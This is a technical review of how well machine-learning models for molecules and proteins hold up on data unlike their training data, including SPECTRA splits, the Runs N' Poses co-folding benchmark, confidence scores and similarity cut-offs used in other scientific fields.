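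A clean split can be defined by capping the similarity of each pair or by minimising the total. Leak-Proof PDBBind, a division of a large collection of protein–ligand complexes, caps sequence identity between the training proteins and the rest at 50%, and ligand similarity at 0.99. DataSAIL, a splitting program, minimises total similarity across the split. The *Addendum* to DataSAIL's original paper reports scores on DataSAIL's own leakage measure of 0.448 for Leak-Proof PDBBind, 0.428 for a DataSAIL split that controls both proteins and ligands, 0.545 for one that controls only proteins, and 0.633 for one that controls only ligands. A cap excludes the closest pairs but allows any number of moderately close ones, while a low total can still include a few very close pairs. If the evaluator compares proteins only by sequence, both approaches can also miss nearly identical binding pockets, as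 *Topological deep learning for drug–target interaction, virtual screening, and docking scoring* warns.

Even a perfectly enforced cut-off gives only one accuracy figure, which doesn't show how well the model would do slightly closer to the training data or slightly further away.

### SPECTRA, a series of splits

Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, developed a method called SPECTRA to measure the whole curve. It works as follows:

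1. The evaluator chooses a property that should affect accuracy, and a rule for when two cases share it. In a collection of different proteins, two cases share the property if they match over more than 30% of their alignment. In a collection of variants of one protein, they share it if they have a mutation in common.
2. The program draws a graph with a point for each case and a link between any two cases that share the property.
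3. It puts the cases in random order, keeps the first one, and deletes each case linked to it with a probability called the spectral parameter. A deleted case takes its links with it. The program then moves to the next remaining case and does the same, until it has been through them all.
4. It divides the surviving cases into 80% training data and 20% test data.
5. The evaluator trains a new model on this split and tests it. The spectral parameter runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with three random splits at each value, or 63 splits in all.
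6. The evaluator plots accuracy against the spectral parameter and takes the area under the curve.

At 0 the program deletes nothing, and the result is an ordinary random split. At 1 no two surviving cases share the property. In between, Ektefaie and colleagues report the cross-split overlap, the share of test cases that have the property in common with at least one training case. If $m(s)$ is the model's test score at spectral parameter $s$, the summary is

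$$\text{AUSPC} = \int_0^1 m(s)\,ds$$

In SPECTRA tests of 19 models across 18 datasets, performance tended to fall as the overlap between training and test data fell, and no model was best at every task. When predicting from DNA whether a tuberculosis strain resists the antibiotic rifampicin, a logistic regression scored an AUROC above 0.9 at the highest overlap and 0.5, no better than guessing, at the lowest. A convolutional network and the protein language model ESM2 stayed above 0.7. Commercial rifampicin tests have a related weakness. A few common mutations cause most resistance, and doctors later found that the tests misclassified many patients in regions where rarer mutations are common.

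The 63 splits can also reveal a property that the evaluator overlooked. For rifampicin, the convolutional network's scores varied between splits with the same spectral parameter, by a standard deviation of up to 0.10. Ektefaie and colleagues traced part of this variation to the mutations' positions. Resistance mutations cluster in one short stretch of a gene, and the network did worse when the training mutations covered a different part of that stretch from the test mutations (a rank correlation of −0.51 at a spectral parameter of 0.9). ESM2, which processes a longer piece of the sequence at once, showed no such decline.

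SPECTRA does not control overlap with data used in a model's earlier training. ESM2's area was 0.91 for rifampicin and 0.26 for predicting which coronavirus variants escape antibodies. Across five tasks, the area rose with the number of similar sequences in ESM2's original training set. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first is an AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, and the second is a rank correlation, where guessing scores 0.

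The area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A hypothetical model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 95% to 55% has an area of 0.75, and so does one that stays at 75% throughout, though the two suit different uses. Areas from different datasets are hard to compare even with the same metric, because the horizontal axis is the spectral parameter rather than the overlap. A parameter of 0.475 corresponds to 71% overlap in one protein dataset and 52% in another.

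### What older benchmarks had measured

Ektefaie and colleagues also calculated the overlap of splits that other researchers had used for years. The first three rows below come from TAPE, a set of protein tasks, and the rest cover protein–ligand complexes.

| Split | Cross-split overlap |
|---|---|
| TAPE, protein family | 97% |
| TAPE, protein superfamily | 71% |
| TAPE, protein fold | 81% |
| Leak-Proof PDBBind | 91% |
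| Astex diverse set | 82% |
| EquiBind time split | 76% |
| PoseBusters | 70% |

These percentages depend on the linking rule. Leak-Proof PDBBind permits up to 50% sequence identity, but SPECTRA links two complexes when their proteins are more than 30% similar, so a split can satisfy the first rule and still show 91% overlap. The percentages also don't measure how similar the linked complexes are. PoseBusters has only six points less overlap than the EquiBind split, but the copying program succeeded less than half as often on PoseBusters.

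In the TAPE task, a model must assign a protein to one of 1,195 folds, or overall shapes. The family test set contains close relatives of the training proteins, the superfamily set more distant ones, and the fold set the most distant. Ektefaie and colleagues write that accuracy "decreased by 50%" from the family set to the superfamily set for two models, an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence step by step) and a convolutional network. They don't say whether the decrease is relative or in percentage points.

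The original results for two models in *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE* (2019) fit a drop of about 50 percentage points better than a drop by half. The pretrained LSTM's accuracy fell from 92% to 43%, a loss of 49 points, or 53% of its starting accuracy. The convolutional network that Ektefaie and colleagues cite, DeepSF, is harder to check because TAPE gives only a fold score for it. TAPE's own convolutional network, ResNet, fell from 77% to 31%, a loss of 46 points, or 60% of its starting accuracy.

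On the fold set, the LSTM's accuracy dropped further, to 26%, and ResNet's to 17%. Yet the fold set has more overlap, measured as sequence identity above 30%, than the superfamily set (81% against 71%). This measure evidently misses something that makes the fold set's proteins hard, so ranking test sets by overlap on one property can put them in the wrong order of difficulty.

### Moving the cut-off instead

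Fernández-Díaz and colleagues vary the similarity cut-off while keeping the overlap at zero. At each cut-off, their program links every pair of cases whose similarity is above it, finds the groups that have no links between them, and fills the test set with the smallest groups first. It deletes no cases, so the total amount of data stays the same. The evaluator trains a model at each cut-off and plots its accuracy.

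The shape of this curve depends on the similarity measure. For each of their six drug properties, the table gives the measure they selected, its range (the gap between the highest and lowest cut-offs that still leave at least 18.5% of the data for testing) and the rank correlation between cut-off and accuracy:

| Property | Measure chosen | Range | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute toxicity | MAPc fingerprint | 0.70 | 0.94 |
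| Damage to DNA (Ames test) | MAPc fingerprint | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Liver injury | MAPc fingerprint | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Passage through a cell layer | Molformer embedding | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Half-life in the body | Lipinski descriptors | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Passage through an artificial membrane | Molformer embedding | 0.80 | 0.13 |

No measure worked for the artificial membrane dataset, and it was dropped. It has 1,739 positive cases and only 295 negative ones, and most test sets contained about 200 of the negatives. The test data therefore differed from the training data in the mix of labels as well as in distance.

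The last step is to weight the curve by expected use. The evaluator takes the molecules that the model will have to judge, finds each one's similarity to its nearest training case, and calculates

$$\text{AU-GOOD} = \sum_t w_t\, m_t$$

where $m_t$ is the model's score at cut-off $t$ and $w_t$ is the share of those molecules in the corresponding similarity range. This separates the two invented models with equal areas. Suppose the declining model scores 95, 85, 75, 65 and 55% at five cut-offs, from most to least similar. If 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the expected cases fall in the first four ranges and none in the last, its weighted score is 85%, ahead of the steady model's 75%. With the weights reversed, it scores 65% and loses.

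The weighting needs no labels for the new molecules and no further training. But Fernández-Díaz and colleagues had no follow-up experiments to check whether models achieve the predicted scores in use, and they note that SPECTRA lacks this check too.

### Are the standard chemical splits hard enough?

*Chemical space separation* (Reimer, Do and Green, 2026) compared random, scaffold, UMAP and SPECTRA splits on eight datasets of molecular properties. A UMAP split compresses the molecules' fingerprints to two dimensions, groups the molecules into seven clusters, and uses the cluster closest in size to 20% of the data as the test set.

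In three of the eight datasets, neither scaffold nor UMAP splits had significantly less overlap between training and test data than random splits. Scaffold splits came closest to random where each scaffold had few molecules. Changing a single atom in a ring creates a new scaffold, so two nearly identical molecules can end up on opposite sides of the split. The SPECTRA splits covered a much wider range of overlap, and accuracy fell as overlap decreased.

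Reimer and colleagues measure overlap as the average similarity over all pairs of training and test molecules, so their values aren't comparable with the percentages of Ektefaie and colleagues. This average barely changes when a test molecule has a close match in the training set. If a test molecule has a similarity of 0.95 to one training molecule and 0.10 to the other 999, its average is 0.101, compared with 0.100 without the close match. A scaffold split could therefore remove many close matches and still have nearly the same average overlap as a random split.

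They also compared accuracy for 34 combinations of model and dataset. Scaffold splits differed significantly from random splits in five combinations, and UMAP splits also did in five. All of these involved Chemprop, the only deep-learning model, and in one case it did better on the scaffold split (an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.76). The low count is weaker evidence that the splits are similarly difficult than it seems. With five splits of each kind, the smallest p-value their test can produce is about 0.008, which rises to 0.27 after correcting for 34 comparisons. A model with one score per split therefore could not have reached significance, however large the drop. For example, logistic regression fell from 0.86 on random splits to 0.52 on UMAP splits on a dataset of enzyme inhibitors, but the difference was not significant. The safer conclusion is that a split's name doesn't guarantee its difficulty,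 and that evaluators should measure the distance between training and test data each time.

### Sorting test cases without retraining

Training a model dozens of times is feasible for a small model but not for a large co-folding model, so Škrinjar and colleagues test models that are already trained. They group the test cases into bins by similarity and report a success rate for each bin. A ligand counts as a success if its pose is within 2 Å of the true one and a separate score for its contacts with the protein exceeds 0.8. They randomly resample the cases in each bin 1,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval.

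The most distant bins tend to have the fewest cases, which makes their measured accuracy less certain. At a true success rate of 50%, the 76 systems in the public benchmark's lowest-similarity bin would give an interval of about ±11 percentage points, against ±4.5 for the 477 in the highest-similarity bin. Related systems tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger. Evaluators can plan for small bins when they build the test set. *Machine learning for RNA-targeting drug design* (2025) describes a method that fills each similarity bin with a chosen number of cases.

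Confounding is a more serious problem, because distant cases may be harder for reasons unrelated to the training data. Suppose a model places 90% of small, rigid ligands correctly and 40% of large, flexible ones, regardless of their similarity to the training data. If rigid ligands make up 80% of the nearest bin and 30% of the most distant, success falls from 80% to 55%, even though similarity has no effect. Some test sets are chosen in a way that creates this problem. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) tests one model on four sets of 175,000 molecules each. One set contains the heaviest molecules, which may be difficult both because they are large and because they are unfamiliar.

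One remedy is to compare only cases of similar difficulty, such as ligands of the same size and flexibility. Another is to test the same bins with a method that learned nothing from the training complexes, such as the redocking control in Runs N' Poses. If that method also does worse in the bins least similar to the training data, the cases there are probably harder.

Retraining alone doesn't remove the confounding, because SPECTRA tests on different cases at each step and deletes more data as overlap falls. In some of the small datasets that Reimer and colleagues used, it ran out of molecules before the spectral parameter reached 1. Part of the decline at low overlap may therefore come from smaller training sets. A better-controlled experiment keeps the test cases fixed and trains the model twice, once without their relatives and once without an equal number of unrelated cases. *Resolving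 data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* comes close to this design. The researchers removed training complexes that resembled a standard test set and retrained leading models for predicting binding strength, whose scores then dropped substantially. Their filter also removed redundant complexes within the training data, so determining how much of the drop came from losing the relatives requires a comparison with an equally large random removal.

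## When do predictors of protein–ligand complexes become unreliable?

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. A chemist who knows how a molecule sits in its pocket can work out which atoms to change to make it bind more tightly. Co-folding models predict this arrangement from the protein's sequence and the chemical formula of the small molecule, or ligand. The best known is AlphaFold 3 (2024), and other groups have built Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 with similar designs. All four were trained on structures released by 30 September 2021 in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures.

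For the Runs N' Poses benchmark, Škrinjar and colleagues tested all four predictors on complexes that the PDB released later. They added controls to check whether the unfamiliar complexes were harder for reasons unrelated to the training data.

### How the test works

The benchmark uses PDB structures released up to 9 January 2025. Škrinjar and colleagues kept X-ray structures that show every atom of the ligand and its pocket, and whose largest ligand weighs between 200 and 800 daltons, roughly the range of drug molecules. To stop heavily studied proteins from dominating, they grouped proteins at 80% sequence identity and kept one complex for each combination of protein group and ligands. This left 2,600 complexes with 3,047 ligands to score.

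Every model received the same inputs and produced 25 structures per complex, five from each of five random starting points. The structure with the highest confidence score counted as the model's answer. Some runs failed, for instance because a complex was too big to fit in memory, so the main comparison covers the 2,311 ligands for which all four models returned a result.

A prediction had to meet two conditions to count as a success. The ligand's RMSD from its true pose had to be under 2 Å, a little more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. To calculate it, a program superposes the predicted and true binding sites, measures how far each of the ligand's $n$ atoms is from its true position, and computes

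$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

A ligand can have a low RMSD even if the model got the surrounding protein wrong, so a prediction also had to score above 0.8 on LDDT-PLI. This score compares distances between ligand atoms and nearby protein atoms. For each pair of atoms that are close together in the true structure, the program checks whether the predicted distance is within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å of the true distance. A pair that is off by 1.5 Å passes two of the four checks and contributes 0.5. The score is the average over all pairs, with a penalty for contacts that exist only in the prediction.

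About 8.3% of all predictions passed on RMSD but failed on LDDT-PLI. One had an RMSD of 1.63 Å but an LDDT-PLI of only 0.43 because the pocket had the wrong shape. Another 1.6% passed on LDDT-PLI but failed on RMSD, in some cases because a loose end of the ligand pointed in a different direction without touching the protein.

Reviewers of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public comments on new papers, raised two doubts about the test set. AlphaFold 3's developers had used structures from after September 2021 to choose between versions of the model, so some benchmark complexes may have influenced that choice. Such overlap would make AlphaFold 3 look more accurate than it is. The reviewers also considered the limit on experimental error too loose, and inaccurate reference structures could make correct predictions look wrong.

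### How accuracy falls

For all four models, success rose with SuCOS–pocket similarity, which is the product of pose overlap and pocket overlap. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than the others. Deep Origin (2026), a company with a competing docking program, puts the four models' accuracy on this benchmark at 75 to 88% for familiar complexes and below 25% for the most novel ones. Two other evaluations of AlphaFold 3 gave 23% and 29% in the lowest similarity bin (0 to 20).

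The same pattern appeared when success required only a low RMSD, and across pockets of different sizes. It also held when Škrinjar and colleagues grouped related complexes into 789 clusters and counted each cluster once, so a few large protein families can't explain it.

The curve has no obvious break at which to set a threshold. As a rough guide, a straight line from 25% success at a similarity of 10 to 80% at a similarity of 90 crosses 50% at about 46. A chemist who can test many candidates might accept 50% odds, but one who needs 90% of predictions to be right would find no similarity range in Deep Origin's figures that is reliable enough.

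A predicted pose can be physically plausible even when the complex is unlike those in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues ran every prediction through PoseBusters, a program that checks for impossible geometry. Among successful predictions, the pass rate was 67% in the lower half of the similarity scale and 72% in the upper half, a difference within the margin of error. The most common faults were atoms of the ligand and protein too close together (23.4% of predictions) and a ligand with the wrong handedness (16%). Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that steers its output away from such faults, fixed most of them, but its success rate was no higher than Boltz-1's and still fell as similarity decreased.

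### Are the distant complexes simply harder?

To answer this, Škrinjar and colleagues used Glide, a conventional docking program that places a ligand in a fixed protein structure by estimating the physical forces between them. They also tried copying poses from the training data. The comparison covers 727 complexes of one protein and one ligand, excluding very common ligands. For every method, including AlphaFold 3, they kept the best of up to 25 poses.

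| Method | Protein structure | Location of the pocket | Success as similarity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redocking | True structure with the ligand removed | True | Roughly level |
| Docking into a prediction | AlphaFold 3's | AlphaFold 3's | Falls |
| Docking into a prediction, pocket given | AlphaFold 3's | True | Falls, but from a higher level |
| Docking into a relative | Model based on the closest training complex | True | Much like the row above |
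| Copying | Model based on the closest training complex | Copied with the pose | Falls |

Redocking works about equally well in every bin, so the ligands in the low bins are no harder to place once the pocket has the right shape. But redocking starts from a pocket already shaped to fit the ligand. If proteins in the low bins change shape more when they bind, they would be harder for a co-folding model whatever it was trained on, and redocking would not reveal this. Škrinjar and colleagues identify the shape of the predicted pocket as the main obstacle to docking into AlphaFold 3's structures, so this possibility remains open.

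Copying from training complexes did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 in the high-similarity bins, particularly when judged by RMSD alone. The copying program reuses a shared fragment, much like the program by Fülöp and colleagues, but takes it from the training complex with the highest SuCOS–pocket similarity. In the low-similarity bins, it did about as well as docking into predicted structures. Its decline there is partly due to missing results, which counted as failures: it returned nothing for 19.5% of complexes with a similarity below 40, compared with 3.9% of those above 70. Choosing the closest training complex required the true pose, so the method tests how well copying could do at best, and chemists couldn't use it to predict unknown poses.

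Some of AlphaFold 3's errors look like copying, although similar accuracy doesn't prove that it copies too. For one ligand, the input formula specified the handedness of a group of atoms, and all four models predicted the mirror image. Škrinjar and colleagues suggest that the models copied a similar group from the closest training complex.

Most of the successes in the low-similarity bins involve very common ligands, including cofactors, which many enzymes need to work, and close relatives of amino acids and of the building blocks of DNA. The training data contain these molecules in many different proteins, so a model can learn how they usually bind even if the pocket in question is not in the data. Without these ligands, success rises more linearly with similarity. The public version of the benchmark on Polaris excludes them, so its low bins are a stricter test for drug-like molecules.

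### Why the usual filters miss the problem

The usual filters, at 40% sequence identity and 85% fingerprint similarity, let through some complexes that a model can get right by recall. Sequence identity can also make a difficult complex look familiar. Complexes with a SuCOS–pocket similarity of only 30 to 40 share, on average, more than 60% of their sequence and 80% of their pocket positions with the closest training complex. Most of the difficulty on this benchmark therefore comes from new poses in known pockets, which a filter on protein sequence alone does not measure. The models usually found the right pocket, and between 90 and 92% of their predictions scored above 0.8 for the arrangement of the residues around it. Predictions with such scores can still include small shifts of side chains that block the ligand.

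In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested how well different measures separate right from wrong predictions on Runs N' Poses, for the four original models and three others. Sequence identity was the least informative measure they compared, and ligand fingerprint similarity was also weak.

PoseBusters is also the name of a widely used set of test complexes, 87% of which have a SuCOS–pocket similarity to the training data above 50. Škrinjar and colleagues think this explains why co-folding models usually score highly on the set. Most complexes in Runs N' Poses are above 50 too, but the paper reports accuracy separately for the rest.

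### Does more training data help?

Boltz-2's training data run to 1 June 2023 and include more than 25,000 PDB entries that Boltz-1 was not trained on. Škrinjar and colleagues compared the two models on complexes released after that date, measuring similarity against each model's own training set. The extra data moved many complexes into higher similarity bins because the training set now contained a closer relative, but Boltz-2 showed no clear advantage over Boltz-1 within a bin.

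A model can therefore improve on average without getting better at unfamiliar cases. Suppose it places 80% of familiar ligands correctly and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If new data raise the share of familiar ligands from 60% to 75%, overall success rises from 60% to 67.5%, although neither rate has changed. The problem also becomes harder to study as the PDB grows, because fewer of the newly released complexes are distant from all earlier ones.

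Another approach is to supplement the training data with artificial complexes. Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025), in *Pearl*, generated a large set of them with physics-based methods. On benchmark complexes released after 1 June 2023, 85.2% of Pearl's predictions were physically valid and within 2 Å of the true pose, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. These rates count only the closest of five predicted poses, which a chemist couldn't pick out without already knowing the true one. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, points out that the success rates of both Pearl and an early version of OpenFold3, an open-source counterpart of AlphaFold 3, still drop considerably for pockets and ligands unlike those in the training set.

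### IsoDDE and the lowest bin

The largest reported gain on unfamiliar complexes comes from IsoDDE, the private drug-design system of Isomorphic Labs, a company spun out of Google DeepMind. The company's technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), gives IsoDDE a success rate of 50% in the lowest bin, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. One of the complexes that only IsoDDE solved involves a hidden pocket that opens between two copies of the immune protein NKG2D when the ligand binds (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

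The lowest bin has only 76 complexes on Polaris. At a success rate of 50%, that gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 384 complexes. The figure of 23.3% can't come from 76 complexes, because 17 successes would give 22.4% and 18 would give 23.7%. It does fit 21 successes out of 90, and Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) tested 90 ligands in the same bin in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*.

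If both rates are based on 90 ligands, IsoDDE placed 45 correctly, or half, and AlphaFold 3 placed 21. Assuming the two results are independent, the 27-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true advantage could be from 13 to 40 points. This calculation is rough because both models were tested on the same ligands, and predictions for related ligands tend to succeed or fail together. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but IsoDDE's true success rate may not be "more than double" AlphaFold 3's.

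It is also unclear how unfamiliar these complexes were to IsoDDE, because the bins measure distance from public structures released by September 2021 and IsoDDE may have trained on others. Scientific American reports that IsoDDE's developer has no plans to reveal how the system works. It also quotes Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, who noted that the developer had sought access to private industry structures and that nobody outside knows how much any such data contributed. If the training set included private relatives of the test complexes, some of those complexes belong in a higher-similarity bin for IsoDDE than for AlphaFold 3.

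Jang and colleagues tested four other models on the lowest bin and on FoldBench, a broader benchmark with the same definition of success for ligands. The counts and margins below follow from their percentages.

| Model | FoldBench, 526 ligand sites | Lowest bin, 90 ligands | Correct in lowest bin | 95% margin in lowest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% | 26 | ±9.4 points |
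| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% | 25 | ±9.3 points |
| Protenix-v1 | 62.7% | 21.1% | 19 | ±8.4 points |
| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 15.6% | 14 | ±7.5 points |

AlphaFold 3 got 26 of these ligands right, while its success rate in the IsoDDE report would give 21. Differences in settings or in the choice of ligands could explain this, so a gap of five or six points between models from different papers is weak evidence that one is better. Protenix-v1 did slightly better than AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench, but in the lowest bin it got seven fewer ligands right, which could be chance.

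Jang and colleagues also combined the models using SoupFold, a method that averages the internal representations four models build of a complex and uses one of the four to turn the average into a structure. On antibodies bound to their targets in FoldBench, this raised the share of acceptable predictions by 14 percentage points with Protenix-v1 as the final model and by 11 with ESMFold2. In the lowest bin of Runs N' Poses, it added four correct ligands for Protenix-v1 and one for ESMFold2, but neither did better than AlphaFold 3 alone. Combining models trained on largely the same archive may add too little information about complexes unlike any in it.

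Deep Origin claims that its program DODock, which combines machine learning with physics, is 89% accurate on familiar complexes and over 50% accurate on the most novel ones. Docking programs normally start from a protein structure, whereas co-folding models have to predict one, so comparing their accuracy may be unfair.

### Results on new drug targets

A benchmark made from PDB releases reflects what crystallographers chose to study. OpenBind, a British project building a very large public collection of protein–ligand structures, provides a different kind of test, with hundreds of new ligands on a few proteins. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that the project's own co-folding model, OpenBind-0, succeeded on 92.2% of the ligands for a protease from the virus EV-A71 and 28.2% of those for the enzyme FatA when the best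 of 25 poses was counted. Co-folding models had success rates below 10% on the polymerases of the dengue and Zika viruses.

The models did poorly on the polymerases partly because these proteins had low similarity to the training data. The polymerases are also very flexible, and the models often put the ligand in the wrong pocket, which was rarely the main problem in Runs N' Poses. An average success rate over many proteins is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for a single protein, which could be 90% or 7%.

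Genesis Molecular AI's *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) reports that an improved version of Pearl succeeded on 78% of 802 ligands of the EV-A71 protease, again with the best of 25 poses, and on 55% with one pose per ligand. The protease is rare in public databases, and a loop next to its pocket has to move by about 4 Å before any of the ligands can fit, so the model can't have relied on many close examples. But the system received a crystal structure of the protease without a ligand. And since all 802 ligands bind to the same protein, a model that predicts the loop's movement correctly once will probably do so for most of them. The result is therefore good evidence about this protease but much weaker evidence about new proteins.

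### Do confidence scores give a warning?

A chemist with a new prediction can't calculate its SuCOS–pocket similarity, but co-folding models output confidence scores. Škrinjar and colleagues examined one of these scores, ipTM, which is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how accurately it has positioned the ligand and protein relative to each other.

The ipTM cut-off that best separated right from wrong predictions was 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3, 0.95 for Boltz-1 and 0.99 for Protenix, so a score of 0.93 would count as trustworthy from Chai-1 but untrustworthy from Protenix. The PREreview reviewers add that a cut-off tuned on this benchmark may not suit other structures, even for the same model.

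Škrinjar and colleagues then tested the cut-offs in each similarity bin on 250 right and 250 wrong predictions. Boltz-1's cut-off classified 70 to 90% of them correctly, depending on the bin, and those for the other three models classified less than 75% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy did not steadily decline as similarity fell, which suggests that ipTM is about as informative far from the training data as close to it.

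A high score is still more reassuring for some complexes than for others, because real predictions aren't split evenly between right and wrong. Suppose a cut-off correctly classifies 75% of right predictions and 75% of wrong ones. The table applies it to 400 familiar complexes, of which the model gets 80% right, and 400 unfamiliar ones, of which it gets 25% right.

| | Right and above cut-off | Wrong and above cut-off | Share of accepted predictions that are right |
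|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar complexes | 240 of 320 | 20 of 80 | 92% |
| Unfamiliar complexes | 75 of 100 | 75 of 300 | 50% |

The check is equally accurate in both rows, but on unfamiliar complexes half of the predictions it accepts are wrong. To interpret the score, a user would need to know roughly how familiar the complex is.

Confidence scores are even less useful for choosing among a model's 25 poses. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the top-ranked pose was usually little better than one picked at random. Across seven models, Broster and colleagues measured success rates of 60.4% for the pose with the highest ipTM and 58.6% for a random pose. One reason is that in about three-quarters of cases the 25 poses were all right or all wrong, so the choice made no difference. Better ranking wouldn't remove the dependence on similarity, because the success rate of the best pose in each set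 of 25 also declined in the lower-similarity bins.

### Agreement among repeated predictions

Broster and colleagues noticed that the poses in an all-correct set were nearly identical, at an average of 0.30 Å apart, while those in an all-wrong set were 3.11 Å apart. They turned this into a measure called the CORE score. A program finds the three closest neighbours of each pose and gives each neighbour, at an RMSD of $d$ ångströms, a credit of

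$$c(d) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

The CORE score is the average of these credits, of which a set of 25 poses has 75.

The score is 0.85 if every pose has three neighbours at a distance of 0.3 Å, and 0 if no pose has a neighbour within 2 Å. The calculation uses only the predictions, so it works before anyone has solved the structure.

The AUROC here is the probability that a measure scores a correct prediction higher than an incorrect one. Averaged over the seven models, it was 0.757 for ipTM, 0.771 for SuCOS–pocket similarity and 0.866 for CORE. In the tenth of cases with the lowest CORE scores, 5.8% of top-ranked predictions were right, compared with 27.3% in the tenth with the lowest ipTM, so a low CORE score is a much better warning. The two measures were closer in the highest-scoring tenth, where 96.1% were right for CORE and 92.1% for ipTM.

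When CORE and similarity disagreed, CORE was usually more reliable. Predictions were right in 82.4% of the 205 cases with low similarity but close agreement among the poses, and in 30.7% of the 212 cases with high similarity but scattered poses. Averaging the distances between all pairs of poses did nearly as well as CORE, with an AUROC of 0.848, so the exact formula matters little.

CORE requires many predictions for each complex, and Broster and colleagues have tested it only on proteins with small molecules. It also depends on current models predicting varied poses when they are wrong. A model can predict the same wrong pose 25 times, and CORE would give that prediction a high score.

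## What cut-offs do other scientific predictors use?

Co-folding models lose accuracy gradually, so any cut-off for them is partly a choice. Researchers in other fields face the same difficulty, but several have chosen a number or a rule. Some measured a model's error under different conditions and put the cut-off where the error became too large. Others used only the spread of the training data and treated any case beyond it as unfamiliar. A cut-off based on spread needs no new labels, but it gives no information about accuracy until someone compares it with measured error.

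| Field | Cut-off | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | About 30 related sequences | Measured accuracy |
| RNA | A family or shape absent from the training data | Biological grouping or convention |
| Drug chemistry | Three times the average leverage (a distance from the centre of the training data) | Spread of the training data |
| Environmental maps | The largest ordinary gap between training sites | Spread of the training data, then checked against error |
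| Atomic simulation | An extrapolation grade of about 2 to collect new data and 10 to stop | The model's mathematics, adjusted by experience |
| Weather | The local record in the training data | Range of the training data |

### Single proteins

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2021 model, predicts the structure of a single protein from its sequence and those of its evolutionary relatives. A search program finds the related sequences in large databases and lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment. Positions that touch in the folded protein often change together during evolution, so the alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. The alignment's depth at any position is the number of sequences that cover that position.

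*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that accuracy falls substantially when the median depth of the sequence alignment is below about 30 sequences, and that depth beyond about 100 brings only small gains. Both numbers come from accuracy measured on known structures. The paper hypothesizes that the model needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape early in its calculation, but not to refine it.

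Alignment depth measures how much evidence the model receives about the protein it is predicting, not how far that protein is from the training data. The alignment can be shallow even when the training structures include a close relative, or deep when the protein has a new shape. Unlike SuCOS–pocket similarity, depth doesn't require the true structure, so a biologist can check it before relying on a prediction.

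The cut-off of 30 sequences is specific to AlphaFold 2. *Deep learning extends de novo protein modelling coverage of genomes* reports that an earlier program, DMPfold, had a 22% chance of finding the correct fold with 50 to 100 sequences, 38% with 100 to 200, and 84% with 10,000 or more. Its accuracy was still rising at sequence counts where AlphaFold 2's had levelled off.

Other researchers have adopted the cut-off of 30 without testing whether accuracy changes at that depth. *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust* used it to pick 473 proteins that might benefit from a larger sequence database. AlphaFold 2's alignment for each had a depth below 30, and the study ran the model on them again with a database built from 19 billion sequences.

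A protein with no known relatives has an alignment that contains only itself, so it lies at the bottom of the curve. Some newer models use information from a protein language model trained on a huge collection of single sequences. This may not help much with such proteins, because the language model's training data also contain few similar sequences. In the SPECTRA tests, ESM2 tended to do worse on proteins with few similar sequences in its training data.

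### RNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of bases that folds back on itself as bases pair up. The list of pairs is its secondary structure. Biologists group RNAs into families whose members share an ancestor and much of their folding pattern. Structure predictors are usually tested on whole families left out of their training data, so the split is based on family labels and has no numerical cut-off.

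*Deep learning models for RNA secondary structure prediction (probably) do not generalize* (Szikszai, Wise and colleagues, 2022) compared a simple deep-learning model's accuracy on familiar and held-out RNA families. It measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of predicted base pairs that are right with the share of true pairs the model finds. F1 fell by 36% on held-out families, according to the review *Machine Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Prediction* (2025). Older programs rely on thermodynamic rules or simpler statistics. The best of them find about 70% of known pairs, and researchers think they generalise well to new structures, as *Deep learning for RNA secondary structure determination* notes.

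Tests on held-out families have since become common, but they haven't replaced the easier ones. *RIBOSPAN* (2026) presents a large RNA model and uses both kinds. In one test, the training and test data share families. The other holds out each of nine families in turn, with 3,865 test sequences in all. In the held-out test, one version of the model beats a rival in seven of the nine families, and another version beats it in six. The overall score is an average over sequences, so large families count for more than small ones.

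In *Limits of deep-learning-based RNA prediction methods*, Ludaic and Elofsson (2026) used a numerical cut-off for similarity between three-dimensional shapes. They tested ten methods on 79 single RNA chains and called a chain "easy" if its TM-score to some training structure reached 0.5, and "hard" otherwise. AlphaFold 3's predictions had an average TM-score of 0.468 on the easy chains and 0.245 on the hard ones. Ludaic and Elofsson count a prediction as successful above 0.45, so the easy average only just passes. Accuracy rose gradually with similarity, and the results show no natural boundary at 0.5.

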